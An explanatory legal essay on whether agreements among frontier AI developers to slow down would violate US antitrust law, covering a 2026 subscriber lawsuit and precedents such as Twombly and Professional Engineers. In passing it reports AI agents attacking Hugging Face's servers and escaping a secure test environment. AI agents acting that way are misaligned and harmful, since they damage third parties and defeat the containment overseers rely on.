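# Antitrust law and agreements among AI developers to slow down

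## When does slowing down together count as an agreement?

Several leading AI developers say that they would slow down if their rivals did too, and the head of one of them, Anthropic, has asked the US government to help them talk about it. But competitors who agree to limit what they make can break antitrust law, the American name for competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement requires at least two parties, so a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) does not violate Section 1 by deciding on its own to halt a training run or hold back a finished model, however much its customers want the model. Its reasons make no difference, whether it fears what it has built or just wants to spend the money elsewhere.

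A developer can also halt because a rival has halted. In a market with few sellers, each firm watches the others and adjusts, which lawyers call conscious parallelism. Since at least *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court has refused to treat this behavior in itself as an agreement. Suppose one developer announces that it has suspended a run after a safety incident, and a second, now under less pressure, suspends its own the next day. If the public announcement was the only communication between them, there is no Section 1 case.

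In September 2026 a group of subscribers sued four developers over an alleged slowdown pact, but even they do not object to a company slowing its own progress for safety's sake, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. According to The Indian Express, the technology investor David Sacks taunted the companies by asking why they needed government help to slow down when nothing was stopping them. The developers say they are stopping each other. They want some assurance about what their rivals will do, and antitrust courts look for that kind of assurance between rivals when deciding whether there is an agreement.

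### Parallel conduct and the extra evidence

An agreement under antitrust law doesn't have to be written or formal. In *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court accepted "a unity of purpose or a common design and understanding". In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), it required a conscious commitment to a common scheme. People who fix prices rarely put their agreement in writing, so most cases rest on inference, and the parties argue over how much a judge will infer and how early in the case.

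*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) sets the threshold for starting a case, and its facts are fairly similar to those of the AI dispute. Telephone and internet subscribers sued the regional companies that had inherited the old Bell System's local networks. In their original complaint, which Florida State University's law school hosts as *Professor Wang Twombly Complaint OPTIONAL Reading Enrichment* (2026), they sued under Section 1 on behalf of a class of customers who had allegedly paid inflated prices. They sought treble damages (three times the proven loss), an injunction and lawyers' fees. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the plaintiffs were arguing that the companies must have had a pact, because each obstructed new competitors in its own territory and none pursued customers in a neighbour's.

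The Court dismissed the case before the parties had exchanged evidence. A complaint needs "enough factual matter (taken as true) to suggest that an agreement was made", and conduct that could just as well be independent is not enough. Each phone company had its own reasons to resist newcomers and, as a former monopolist, an obvious interest in staying in its home territory. At this stage, the alleged facts must make it reasonable to expect that the companies' files would hold evidence of a deal, but they need not prove a deal or even make one probable. The justices explained that they wanted this filter because searching those files is so expensive that defendants may settle a weak case to avoid it.

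When a complaint relies on published statements, such as essays or social media posts, the judge can read them in full. The Court did this with a newspaper interview the plaintiffs had quoted, in which the chief executive of Qwest, one of the defendants, seemed to say that invading a neighbour's territory would not be right. In the full article, he had also said that the business model made no economic sense, which is an independent reason for staying out.

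The additional facts that turn parallel conduct into a plausible agreement are called "plus factors". Courts have no fixed list, but three recur: a motive to conspire, conduct that would hurt the firm if it acted alone, and signs of communication, such as a meeting followed by an abrupt and simultaneous change of course. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, applies them strictly. In *Kendall v. Visa* (2008), it expected plaintiffs to state in their complaint who agreed with whom, to what, where and when. In *Musical Instruments* (2015), several guitar makers had adopted similar minimum-price policies after trade association meetings, and the plaintiffs offered several plus factors. The court still affirmed the dismissal, because each maker's wish to keep its largest retailer happy was a sufficient reason to adopt the policy on its own.

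The awkward plus factor for AI developers is conduct against self-interest. The case for a pacing agreement (any agreement among frontier developers to limit how fast they develop or release more capable models) usually starts from the claim that a company which slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to those that don't. If that is true, several companies slowing down at once looks hard to explain without an understanding between them. If they do later slow down together, an executive's earlier statement that "we cannot do this alone" becomes evidence against him, and the more sincerely he meant it, the stronger that evidence is.

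A company has a selfish reason to pause and investigate when its own agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) break into somebody else's servers, and that reason gets stronger as incidents accumulate. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training on its most capable model for a little over two weeks, amid alarming behaviour by its agents, before it began rolling the model out. That pause came before any alleged pact. A court that knows this will find it harder to conclude that a later pause by OpenAI would be irrational without an agreement.

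### Agreements made in public, or through somebody else

Rivals can also agree without speaking to each other. The classic case is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on the cheaper cinemas that showed their films later. Each letter listed all eight distributors at the top, so they all knew that the others had received the same demand. They also knew that complying would be profitable only if the rest did too, and they largely complied. The government had no proof that any distributor had talked to another, and the Supreme Court held that it needed none. It was enough that the distributors knew they were being invited to act together and then took part.

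A public statement can serve the same purpose as that letter. In *Petroleum Products* (1990), the Ninth Circuit held that oil companies were not protected merely because they had announced changes in their dealer prices publicly. Evidence that the announcements served little purpose except to help competitors coordinate prices counted against the companies. An announcement with a real audience among customers or investors is much harder to challenge.

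The closest precedent for a conditional promise is a case about airline baggage fees. On an earnings call in October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told analysts that the airline had the software ready to charge for a first checked bag. He said it had held off mainly because Delta, its biggest competitor in Atlanta, did not charge, and he preferred to follow rather than lead. Delta announced a fee within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. Passengers sued, and a federal judge in Atlanta let the claim proceed in 2010. The airlines then spent years producing documents, which did not show a deal. They won in 2017, and the appeals court agreed in 2018. A remark of this kind can therefore be enough to make a company produce documents, but still fall well short of proving an agreement.

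An invitation to collude does not violate Section 1 if nobody accepts it, since one party cannot agree alone. But the Federal Trade Commission has a separate power over "unfair methods of competition" and has used it against such invitations. In 2006 it obtained a consent order against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, without alleging that the company's only rival had accepted its invitation. Valassis's chief executive had told analysts that the company would stop fighting for lost market share, watch for signs of a matching response from the rival, and return to a price war if none came.

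Competitors can also agree through an intermediary who deals with each of them separately. Courts then want evidence of a link among the competitors themselves, beyond their separate dealings with the intermediary. Mealey's reported in December 2025 that the Ninth Circuit had declined to rehear a case about Las Vegas casino hotels that used the same pricing software. This left in place the panel's ruling that the casinos did not break antitrust law by independently choosing the same tool, even when prices went up. By the same reasoning, AI developers do not form an agreement merely by each hiring the same outside auditor or consulting the same standards body. That changes if each developer signs up on the understanding that the others will too and that the auditor or standards body will tell all of them when to stop.

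### "We will slow down if the others verifiably do"

A plaintiff's lawyer would read this sentence as an offer. The speaker addresses identifiable recipients ("the others") and states both what the speaker will do and on what condition. The word "verifiably" strengthens the plaintiff's case, because cartels tend to fall apart when members can cheat unseen, and verification would expose cheating. A rival could accept in words ("so will we") or, under *Interstate Circuit*, by slowing down in a way that others can check.

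A lawyer for the developer would point out that the sentence doesn't say how much the developer would slow down, when it would start, how the slowdown would be measured, or when it would end. If two companies each say "I will if you will", taken literally, those statements allow both to do nothing forever without breaking their word. Neither is committed until one goes first in reliance on the other, or they settle on a date or a threshold. That further step creates most of the legal risk. If a court found that the companies had discussed timing in private calls after making the statements and before slowing down, it would have little trouble finding an agreement.

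The question is hard when the developers have held no calls with each other. Developer A slows down, and developer B, which had publicly promised to match any slowdown, does the same. B's promise gave A some assurance that it would not fall behind, and A may well have relied on it. Existing cases do not settle whether that reliance amounts to an agreement. The airline baggage-fee litigation suggests that the claim would survive an early motion to dismiss and that the outcome would then depend on A's internal documents. If they show that A would have slowed down anyway, A should win.

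A company's conditional statement about slowing down is risky when it depends on what rivals do, because a rival can accept it as an offer. A company can avoid this risk by saying, "We would support a law that slows everybody, and we would obey it," because the condition is an act of government and gives rivals no offer to accept. It can also describe its own safety thresholds and say that it will stop when it reaches them, whatever anybody else does.

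### What the chief executives wrote in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to keep it safe and called on the industry to cooperate in slowing it down. His plan included giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI shared the essay about an hour later with the comment "Dario is right", according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), a Spanish-language legal commentary. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day.

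These statements can easily be read as an exchange of promises. The speakers run the companies and can bind them. Each knew, or could see within hours, that the others were saying yes, as the film distributors could see from the names at the head of the letter. Altman went furthest. The Indian Express quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", calling independent evaluators a great idea, and adding "we will do the same".

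But his promise to do the same was about evaluators. On pace, he gave his view of what "we" need, with no figure, date or model. Musk's three words could endorse any sentence in a long essay. Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct", which is close to saying that no deal exists yet, and he used the occasion to promote Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body. On the Sunday, Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators and broader work on mechanisms "to make this more than just talk", which also suggests he thinks the mechanisms are still missing.

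Amodei's text could help either side. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed* (2026) quotes him asking the government to mediate such discussions "or at least enable" them, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The request suggests that the discussions were presumably unfinished, but also that he plainly knew antitrust law was an obstacle. Altman's second post, on 13 September, is the most awkward for the defence, because it said OpenAI did not believe it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this ...". However, the work he described was shared standards for misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), monitoring and safety, and he did not mention a cap on training.

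Together, the posts read as a real commitment by two companies to admit evaluators, but only as a shared opinion about speed. The posts alone are not an agreement to slow down, though later conduct or private talks could turn that opinion into one.

### Asking the government together

Much of what the executives wrote was addressed to Washington, and competitors enjoy broad protection when they lobby jointly. This protection, called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, is named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), a group of railroads had run a misleading publicity campaign for laws against long-distance trucking. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint attempts to persuade a legislature, even when the aim is to cripple a competitor. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying executive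 officials, and later cases extended it to petitioning agencies and courts. Four frontier developers may therefore sign one letter asking Congress to limit the size of training runs, even if the limit would suit them or hurt smaller firms. They may also ask together for an exemption from antitrust law.

The protection covers the request and any restraint the government then imposes, but not a restraint the petitioners impose on themselves in the meantime. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city did raise them, but the lawyers lost the case because the boycott was itself the restraint of trade and its political purpose did not excuse it. An agreement among developers to stop training "until Congress acts" would face almost the same objection.

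The protection for lobbying is also limited when companies act through private standards bodies. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members and voted down a rival plastic product. They argued that this was in effect lobbying, because state and local governments routinely turned the association's code into law. The Court disagreed because the association was private and its members had economic interests of their own. The body that Hassabis has proposed would write assessment protocols and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories. *Allied Tube* does not forbid this, but contact with agencies would not by itself exempt the members' decisions among themselves from antitrust law. Sham petitions, filed to burden a competitor through the process and without real interest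 in the result, are not protected either.

Government approval also offers little protection without a statute behind it. On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary self-regulation accord with leading AI companies. Legal 500 points out that the government invited the companies to regulate themselves together without giving them immunity for doing so, even though some of them were defendants at the time in a suit about agreeing on voluntary standards.

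Protected lobbying cannot itself be the violation, but under *Pennington* trial judges may admit it as evidence when it helps show the purpose of other conduct. A joint public appeal can therefore be used in court as proof of motive.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers filed their suit on 18 September 2026, six days after the essay, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, formerly Musk's xAI, which he folded into SpaceX in February and rebranded in July (KQED, 2026). The plaintiffs are users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide. Nick Rowley is their lead lawyer.

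The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was the offer and that the posts by Altman, Musk and Hassabis were the public acceptance. In the summary by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the rivals "confirmed their agreement the same day". The plaintiffs also say that the coordination began to form earlier. They cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

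The subscribers allege that a pact to slow down reduces the value of their subscriptions. They pay every month for a product that competition keeps improving, so slower improvement means less progress for the same money, according to the argument in TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They need to show some loss, though not a rise in prices, and six days is a short time for a chatbot to become worse than it would have been. Huamani's account gives no damages figure and no list of remedies. The statutes that the *Twombly* subscribers used, which are the usual ones for a private antitrust class action, allow treble damages for a loss already suffered and an injunction against a threatened one. The injunction seems to fit these facts better.

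To account for the petitioning doctrine, the plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation, or asking for an antitrust exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of the companies agreeing among themselves first. A court would consider whether safety could justify such an agreement only if it found that one existed.

The rulings reported so far concern who belongs in the case. SpaceXAI asked the court to separate the claims against it and tried to move the dispute from court to private arbitration. Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs had opposed both efforts. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the claims. Three days later, Legal 500 still described the main question as one for the San Francisco judge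 to answer.

The November refusal may mean only that an alleged conspiracy connects the claims closely enough for them to be heard together. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can sue several defendants together if the claims arise from the same transaction or series of transactions and share a common question. In June another judge of the same court, P. Casey Pitts, split up a copyright suit against Anthropic, Google, xAI and others. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Nvidia Sway Judge to Split Authors’ AI Copyright Suit* (2026) reported that the claim that all of them had used the same library of pirated books was not enough to keep them in one case. A procedural win is also weak evidence that a claim will succeed on the merits. In an unrelated suit by ChatGPT users against Microsoft over its cloud-computing terms with OpenAI, a California federal judge refused to order arbitration but dismissed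 the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

In alleging an agreement, the plaintiffs have some advantages over the *Twombly* subscribers. They can name the speakers, the words and the day, which is much of what *Kendall* requires, so they don't have to infer an agreement from silence. The July statement also helps them because it puts in writing that the companies feel unable to slow down alone, although employees signed it and it was addressed to governments. Under *Interstate Circuit*, they don't have to prove a private conversation.

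The plaintiffs' biggest problem is the content of the supposed deal. If the posts are themselves the agreement, a judge will want to find in them, with little inference, what each company bound itself to do. The reported quotations don't show what Google promised not to train or when SpaceXAI would have been in breach. The judge can also read the whole essay, as the justices read the whole Qwest interview, and will see that its author asks for a waiver so that talks can take place. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest because it rests on three words and a shared link. OpenAI is more exposed because Altman did promise something, but he promised to let in evaluators, which does subscribers no obvious harm.

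Later conduct could fill the gap, but the plaintiffs would have to distinguish compliance with an agreement from ordinary alarm. Late in September OpenAI paused training for a second time because, according to a Fortune headline, its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A plaintiff can argue that OpenAI was carrying out the September bargain. But a frightened company would also pause without a bargain, and under *Twombly* a complaint fails if its facts fit both explanations equally well. Messages among the four companies about which runs to hold and for how long, whether sent before or after 12 September, would make the suit much stronger, but the press accounts don't mention any.

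## Can safety justify an agreement that limits competition?

Suppose a plaintiff proves that several frontier developers agreed to a joint pause, in which all of them stop certain training runs or releases until stated conditions are met. The developers will answer that they did it to prevent a disaster. The judge's classification of the agreement determines whether the court hears any evidence about that disaster. Under the per se rule, some agreements among competitors are illegal whatever their reasons or effects. Under the rule of reason, which governs most others, a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Holland & Knight, an American law firm that analysed pacing agreements after Amodei's essay appeared, considers the choice between these rules decisive.

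### Why a pause looks like an output restriction

The per se rule covers price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets. It also covers output restrictions, which are agreements among competitors to produce, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. Courts treat a joint cut in output like a joint rise in price because customers buy less when the price rises and bid the price up when supply falls.

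Felstead (2025), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, included output restrictions among the antitrust concerns that cooperation on AI safety raises. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applied that concern to a joint pause, which he described as in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

The comparison isn't exact, because during a pause on training, developers would go on selling the models they already have, and might even sell more of them. Customers would instead lose a better product that hasn't come out yet. But US enforcers objected to an agreed delay in new technology as early as 1969, when the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for jointly holding back devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on whether such a delay is illegal per se.

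The main precedent on agreements that limit output is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could televise and fixed the price broadcasters paid for them. The trial court found that colleges would otherwise have sold many more games, and that the fees bore no relation to viewer demand. On one weekend in 1981, more than 200 stations showed Oklahoma against Southern California, both top-five teams, and four stations showed The Citadel against Appalachian State, but all four teams received the same fee.

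The U.S. Supreme Court said that competitors who agree to limit output ordinarily face the per se rule, because such limits are so likely to harm competition. It still applied the rule of reason to the colleges, since a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules, such as the size of the field. If only one college refused to pay its athletes or made them attend class, it might soon stop winning. AI developers make a very similar complaint when they say that a company that slows down alone falls behind. But unlike the colleges, which needed common rules to have anything to sell, an AI developer can build and sell a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

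Developers might also argue that courts have no experience with AI pauses and should be slow to condemn them. In the NCAA case, the Supreme Court accepted that inexperience is usually a reason for caution, but it considered limits on price and output dangerous enough to condemn without studying the special features of an industry. It also said that good motives do not save an anticompetitive practice. Even under the rule of reason, the NCAA had to justify its plan in competitive terms, whether or not its market power had been proved, and it lost because it could not.

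The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) had a more sympathetic cause. They were Washington lawyers who earned $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it, and they refused new cases until the city paid more. The justices were willing to assume that these rates were unreasonably low, that the rise improved the defence of poor people, and that there would have been no rise without the boycott, at least until Congress changed the federal law that capped the rates. The lawyers still lost, because their joint refusal was a "naked restraint" on price and output, meaning that it limited competition without being part of any wider productive collaboration. The Court declined to judge the "social utility or political wisdom" of such agreements. The appeals court had required proof that the lawyers had market power, but the justices reversed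 its decision, partly because the per se rule is supposed to spare judges a long investigation of the industry.

The lawyers boycotted for their own pay, whereas AI developers would say that they were pausing for everybody's safety. In its 1990 opinion, the Court did contrast the lawyers with the black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, whose boycott of white merchants it had protected in 1982 and who sought equal treatment rather than special advantage for themselves. But the Court also stressed that those residents, unlike business competitors, did not stand to profit from reduced competition. Frontier developers could well profit from it. During a joint pause, each would save the cost of the next training run and keep collecting subscriptions without fear of losing customers to a rival's better model.

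### The steps of the rule of reason

A pause that escapes the per se rule still has to pass the rule of reason. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours strong enforcement, described the procedure in comments to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission:

1. The plaintiff must prove a substantial harm to competition. The proof can be direct, such as evidence that output fell, or indirect, by showing that the defendants have power in a defined market.
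2. The defendants must then show that the restraint benefits competition. The Institute insists that they have to prove this with evidence and that the benefit must not be a pretext, whereas some defendants have argued that it is enough to name one.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could reasonably have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.
4. If the plaintiff fails to show this, some courts weigh the harm against the benefit.

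Courts disagree about whether the final weighing is part of the test. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about limits on what colleges could give their athletes, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) applied the rule of reason but didn't include the weighing when it described the test. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires it. The dispute rarely matters, because only 3% of rule-of-reason cases between 1977 and 2009 reached the weighing, according to a study that the Institute cites.

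A plaintiff could easily show that a joint pause harms competition, since its purpose is to delay better models. A judge might take only a "quick look" at the harm before asking the developers for their justification. Most of the argument would then be about what counts as a benefit. On the Institute's reading of the cases, the benefit must be to competition in the market where the harm occurs. The Institute gives the example of a collaboration that slightly harms a few wealthy buyers of luxury goods and greatly helps a large number of poor workers. On that reading, a court could not excuse the collaboration, even though almost nobody would want to prohibit it. The Institute proposes that the agencies choose not to sue in such cases, but a private plaintiff still could.

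This would be a problem for AI developers, because the people they most want to protect are often outside the market, such as victims of AI-assisted attacks who may never have bought an AI product. The Institute somewhat overstates how settled the point is. In *Alston*, the justices let the NCAA defend limits on athletes' pay by pointing to benefits for viewers, because neither side had objected. But those were supposed to be benefits to competition in another market, and the survival of bystanders is not competition in any market. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which is more accepting of collaboration than the Institute, told the same agencies that cooperation in AI can promote competition. Its test is whether the cooperation harms consumers, which also leaves out people who aren't consumers.

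### The engineers who banned competitive bidding

The leading case on safety as a defence is about the design of buildings and bridges. In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had 69,000 members by the time of the case, added a ban on competitive bidding to its code of ethics. The Society did not tell its members what to charge, but clients were supposed to choose an engineer by background and reputation and only then discuss the fee. If they could not agree on a fee, the client could turn to another engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and, failing that, withdraw.

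The Justice Department sued in 1972. The Society admitted the facts but said that the ban protected the public. It argued that good design takes expensive hours of testing and calculation, and that an engineer who has won a job with a low bid will be tempted to skimp on them, leaving the client with a wasteful or even dangerous structure.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the trial court prohibited the Society's ban on competitive bidding without making any finding on whether bidding had ever led to bad engineering. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court didn't need to consider the evidence for this, because the Society would lose even if it was right about the danger.

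Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, explained that under the rule of reason a court considers only a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it. He traced the rule to an English case of 1711, about a man who had sold a bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise was lawful because it was limited in time and place, and because such promises make it easier to sell a business. Anyone who thinks a whole industry would do better without competition should ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers have done.

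Stevens also treated the Society's defence as an admission that the ban restrained price competition. The ban could protect the public only by keeping fees higher than bidding would have, since otherwise engineers would have felt the same pressure to skimp. The same reasoning applies to a joint pause, which gives safety researchers more time only if more capable models arrive later than they would have under competition. That delay is the harm the plaintiff has to prove.

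According to the opinion, Congress has already decided how competition relates to safety. The Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, and judges may not reopen the question even if that assumption is sometimes wrong. Stevens called the Society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He listed cars, drugs, food and aircraft components among the many things that can seriously harm people if badly made, and said that exempting dangerous products would practically repeal the statute.

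Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. He thinks a court might therefore be more charitable to a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test. The potential for catastrophe does set AI apart, but the harm to third parties does so less, because people who drive over a bridge have no contract with its engineer either, and the justices knew that public safety was at stake.

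Under the ruling, an engineer can still decide alone not to quote a price before understanding the job, and ethical rules can pass the rule of reason if they regulate competition in a way that promotes it. The opinion also mentions with apparent approval lower-court decisions that upheld safety-related limits on how a product is marketed, provided the limits had no anticompetitive effect and served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public or avoiding liability. The Society could also return to the trial court with a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. For AI developers, this suggests that a rule against one well-defined dangerous practice is more likely to survive an antitrust challenge than a halt to all training above a certain size.

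Only five justices joined the reasoning in full. Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist agreed that the ban was illegal, because it stopped even a sophisticated client with a simple project from comparing prices. But they did not want to condemn every ethical rule that reduces competition overall. Blackmun gave the example of a medical association whose minimum competence standards reduce the number of doctors.

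At least one appeals court later showed some sympathy for an agreement with a social purpose. MIT and the Ivy League universities had agreed to give financial aid only according to need and not to outbid each other for gifted students. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia told the trial judge to take seriously MIT's claim that the agreement had opened the universities to poorer students. The case settled before the judge could do so. In *Alston*, however, the Supreme Court unanimously observed that it had regularly refused special treatment to defendants whose restraints supposedly served important social aims beyond competition.

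### A pause as part of joint safety work

David Lawrence disagrees with the pessimistic reading. In March 2026 he was still policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, where he had worked for ten years (MLex, 2026). According to a September report by the French technology site Clubic, he argued on LinkedIn after leaving that agreements which prevent a catastrophic risk increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them.

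An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a wider, legitimate collaboration, like the baker's promise when he sold his shop. Courts judge such a restraint under the rule of reason, even if it would otherwise be illegal per se. Joint safety work would probably qualify as the wider collaboration. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) lists safety initiatives among the kinds of cooperation between AI firms that can promote competition. For example, developers might study a dangerous capability together, write tests for it and develop defences, while each holds back the models that have it.

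A court would have to accept that the joint work needs the pause. A decent argument for this is that a developer may refuse to lend its best researchers, or to reveal a weakness it has found, if its rivals could overtake it in the meantime. But a judge will ask why the researchers can't do the same work while each company decides for itself when to train, and the American Antitrust Institute says that the developers would have the burden of proof.

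Courts have often doubted that a collaboration needed the restriction that came with it. In *General Leaseways* (1984), truck-leasing companies had agreed to repair each other's vehicles on the road and had also restricted where each could operate. The appeals court in Chicago saw the value of the repair network but did not believe it needed the territorial limits. The Institute gives the example of McDonald's, which defended a rule against hiring workers from its other restaurants as part of its franchise system, although it had already dropped the rule and the franchises were operating without it. Developers who had worked together on safety for a year before they paused would have a similar problem, because their collaboration had already worked without the pause.

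John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the developers' own statements have put them in a difficult position. He told reporters that they could have emphasised shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a mere consequence. Holland & Knight likewise thinks a court would view a promise to slow capability development together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise carries much less legal risk because it isn't a pause. Redescribing an agreement without changing its content would achieve little. The leading antitrust treatise, which the Institute quotes, warns that any cartel could otherwise protect itself by attaching its agreement to some lawful deal.

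Even if the developers win this argument, harm to outsiders still does not count. The doctrine only exempts them from the per se rule, and they must then show a benefit under the rule of reason like anyone else.

### More output in the long run

Lawrence's other claim, that preventing a catastrophe increases output, is an attempt to show such a benefit. Lawrence argues that customers will get more and better AI over time if the industry does not first cause a disaster that destroys trust or leads governments to close it down. This avoids the engineers' mistake of arguing that something else matters more than competition.

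The developers would have to prove that a pause lowers the risk of disaster enough to outweigh the lost output. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would reduce output by six months' worth and that a disaster would close the market for ten years. Six months is a twentieth of ten years, so the pause raises expected output if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than five percentage points. The threshold is lower if customers can keep using existing models during the pause, because they then lose only the improvements. It is also lower if the disaster would close the market permanently.

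The developers would therefore have to estimate, at least as a range, how much the pause reduces the risk. They would have to support that estimate with evidence about an event that has never happened, and their own experts would work for companies that might profit from the pause. The claimed benefit was easier to check in *NCAA*. If the television plan had made the colleges more efficient, there would have been more games on television at lower prices, and the trial court had found the opposite. Nobody can count the disasters that a pause prevented. Since the defendants have to prove the benefit, uncertainty about the risk weakens their case.

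A judge might also suspect that this is the engineers' defence restated in economic language. The appeals court in *NCAA* rejected one of the colleges' arguments because it amounted to saying that "competition will destroy the market", which is inconsistent with the policy of the Sherman Act. Developers would have to distinguish a specific accident from the normal results of competition. They could do this best after an incident, if a known type of model had a known fault and the pause ended when they fixed it. A general feeling that AI is moving too fast would look much more like a complaint about competition itself.

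The output argument also has an odd implication for catastrophes. The deaths of people who never bought a model would matter legally only to the extent that they reduced later trade in AI, so a disaster that killed many people but left the market intact would count for very little.

### Buyers who cannot judge safety

Another argument is that buyers can't judge how safe a model is. A subscriber can tell whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would deceive its operators or help a stranger make a weapon. Developers that spend less on safety can therefore undercut more careful ones, which may then have to cut their own spending. A common minimum standard could correct this market failure by letting buyers compare models on price and capability without worrying about hidden dangers.

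Courts accept safety as part of quality. In *Epic v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit counted the iPhone's security and privacy as legitimate benefits of Apple's restrictions on apps because they distinguished the iPhone from competing phones. But a joint pause does not distinguish one developer from another, and it prevents any of them from winning customers by being more careful than the rest. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and formerly the second-ranking official in the Antitrust Division, has warned that developers could be accused of fixing quality if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. Both objections depend on the idea that rivals should compete on safety.

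The court would have to accept that buyers want safety and that competition fails to supply it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disputes the second point. According to Clubic, he argues that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour themselves because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. A judge who agreed with him would find no market failure to correct. Incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face are evidence against his view, but they mostly show that developers misjudged their own systems and reveal less about what customers knew.

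Two Supreme Court cases about dentists show that the legality of an agreement can depend heavily on the remedy that competitors choose. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, fearing that insurers would misread them and deny necessary treatment. The Court compared this argument to the engineers' defence and rejected it. In *California Dental* (1999), a dental association restricted advertisements about discounts and quality. The Court thought these limits might protect patients from misleading claims that they could not check, and it declined, by five votes to four, to condemn them after a quick look. The Federal Trade Commission eventually lost that case. A shared safety test with published results would resemble the advertising rules, at least if it helped buyers compare models. A pause withholds the product even from informed buyers,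 so a plaintiff could propose the less restrictive alternative of publishing the test results and letting customers decide.

Publication would do little for bystanders. A company that wants a model to do its accounts may not care that the same model could help somebody attack a power grid. This is also a market failure, which economists call an externality, but it would persist even if buyers had perfect information. A pause that fixed it would therefore be hard to present as an improvement in competition. European law has an exception that can cover some collective benefits, but Section 1 has no such exception.

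### Rules made by a profession

Cullen O'Keefe suggests a different approach in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*. Doctors, lawyers and engineers regulate themselves in ways that limit competition, and the Supreme Court has sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to restrictions that would be per se illegal in other businesses. The idea goes back to a footnote in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975). The Court struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers but said that the public service aspect of a profession might sometimes justify different treatment.

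O'Keefe derives conditions from these cases. A professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect price or the level of output, and it must correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the work. He thinks an ethical standard prohibiting members from building unsafe AI could plausibly meet these conditions if the body behind it resembled the American Medical Association or the American Bar Association. He sees a "colorable argument" that such a standard deserves the rule of reason, but he does not say that it would survive that test.

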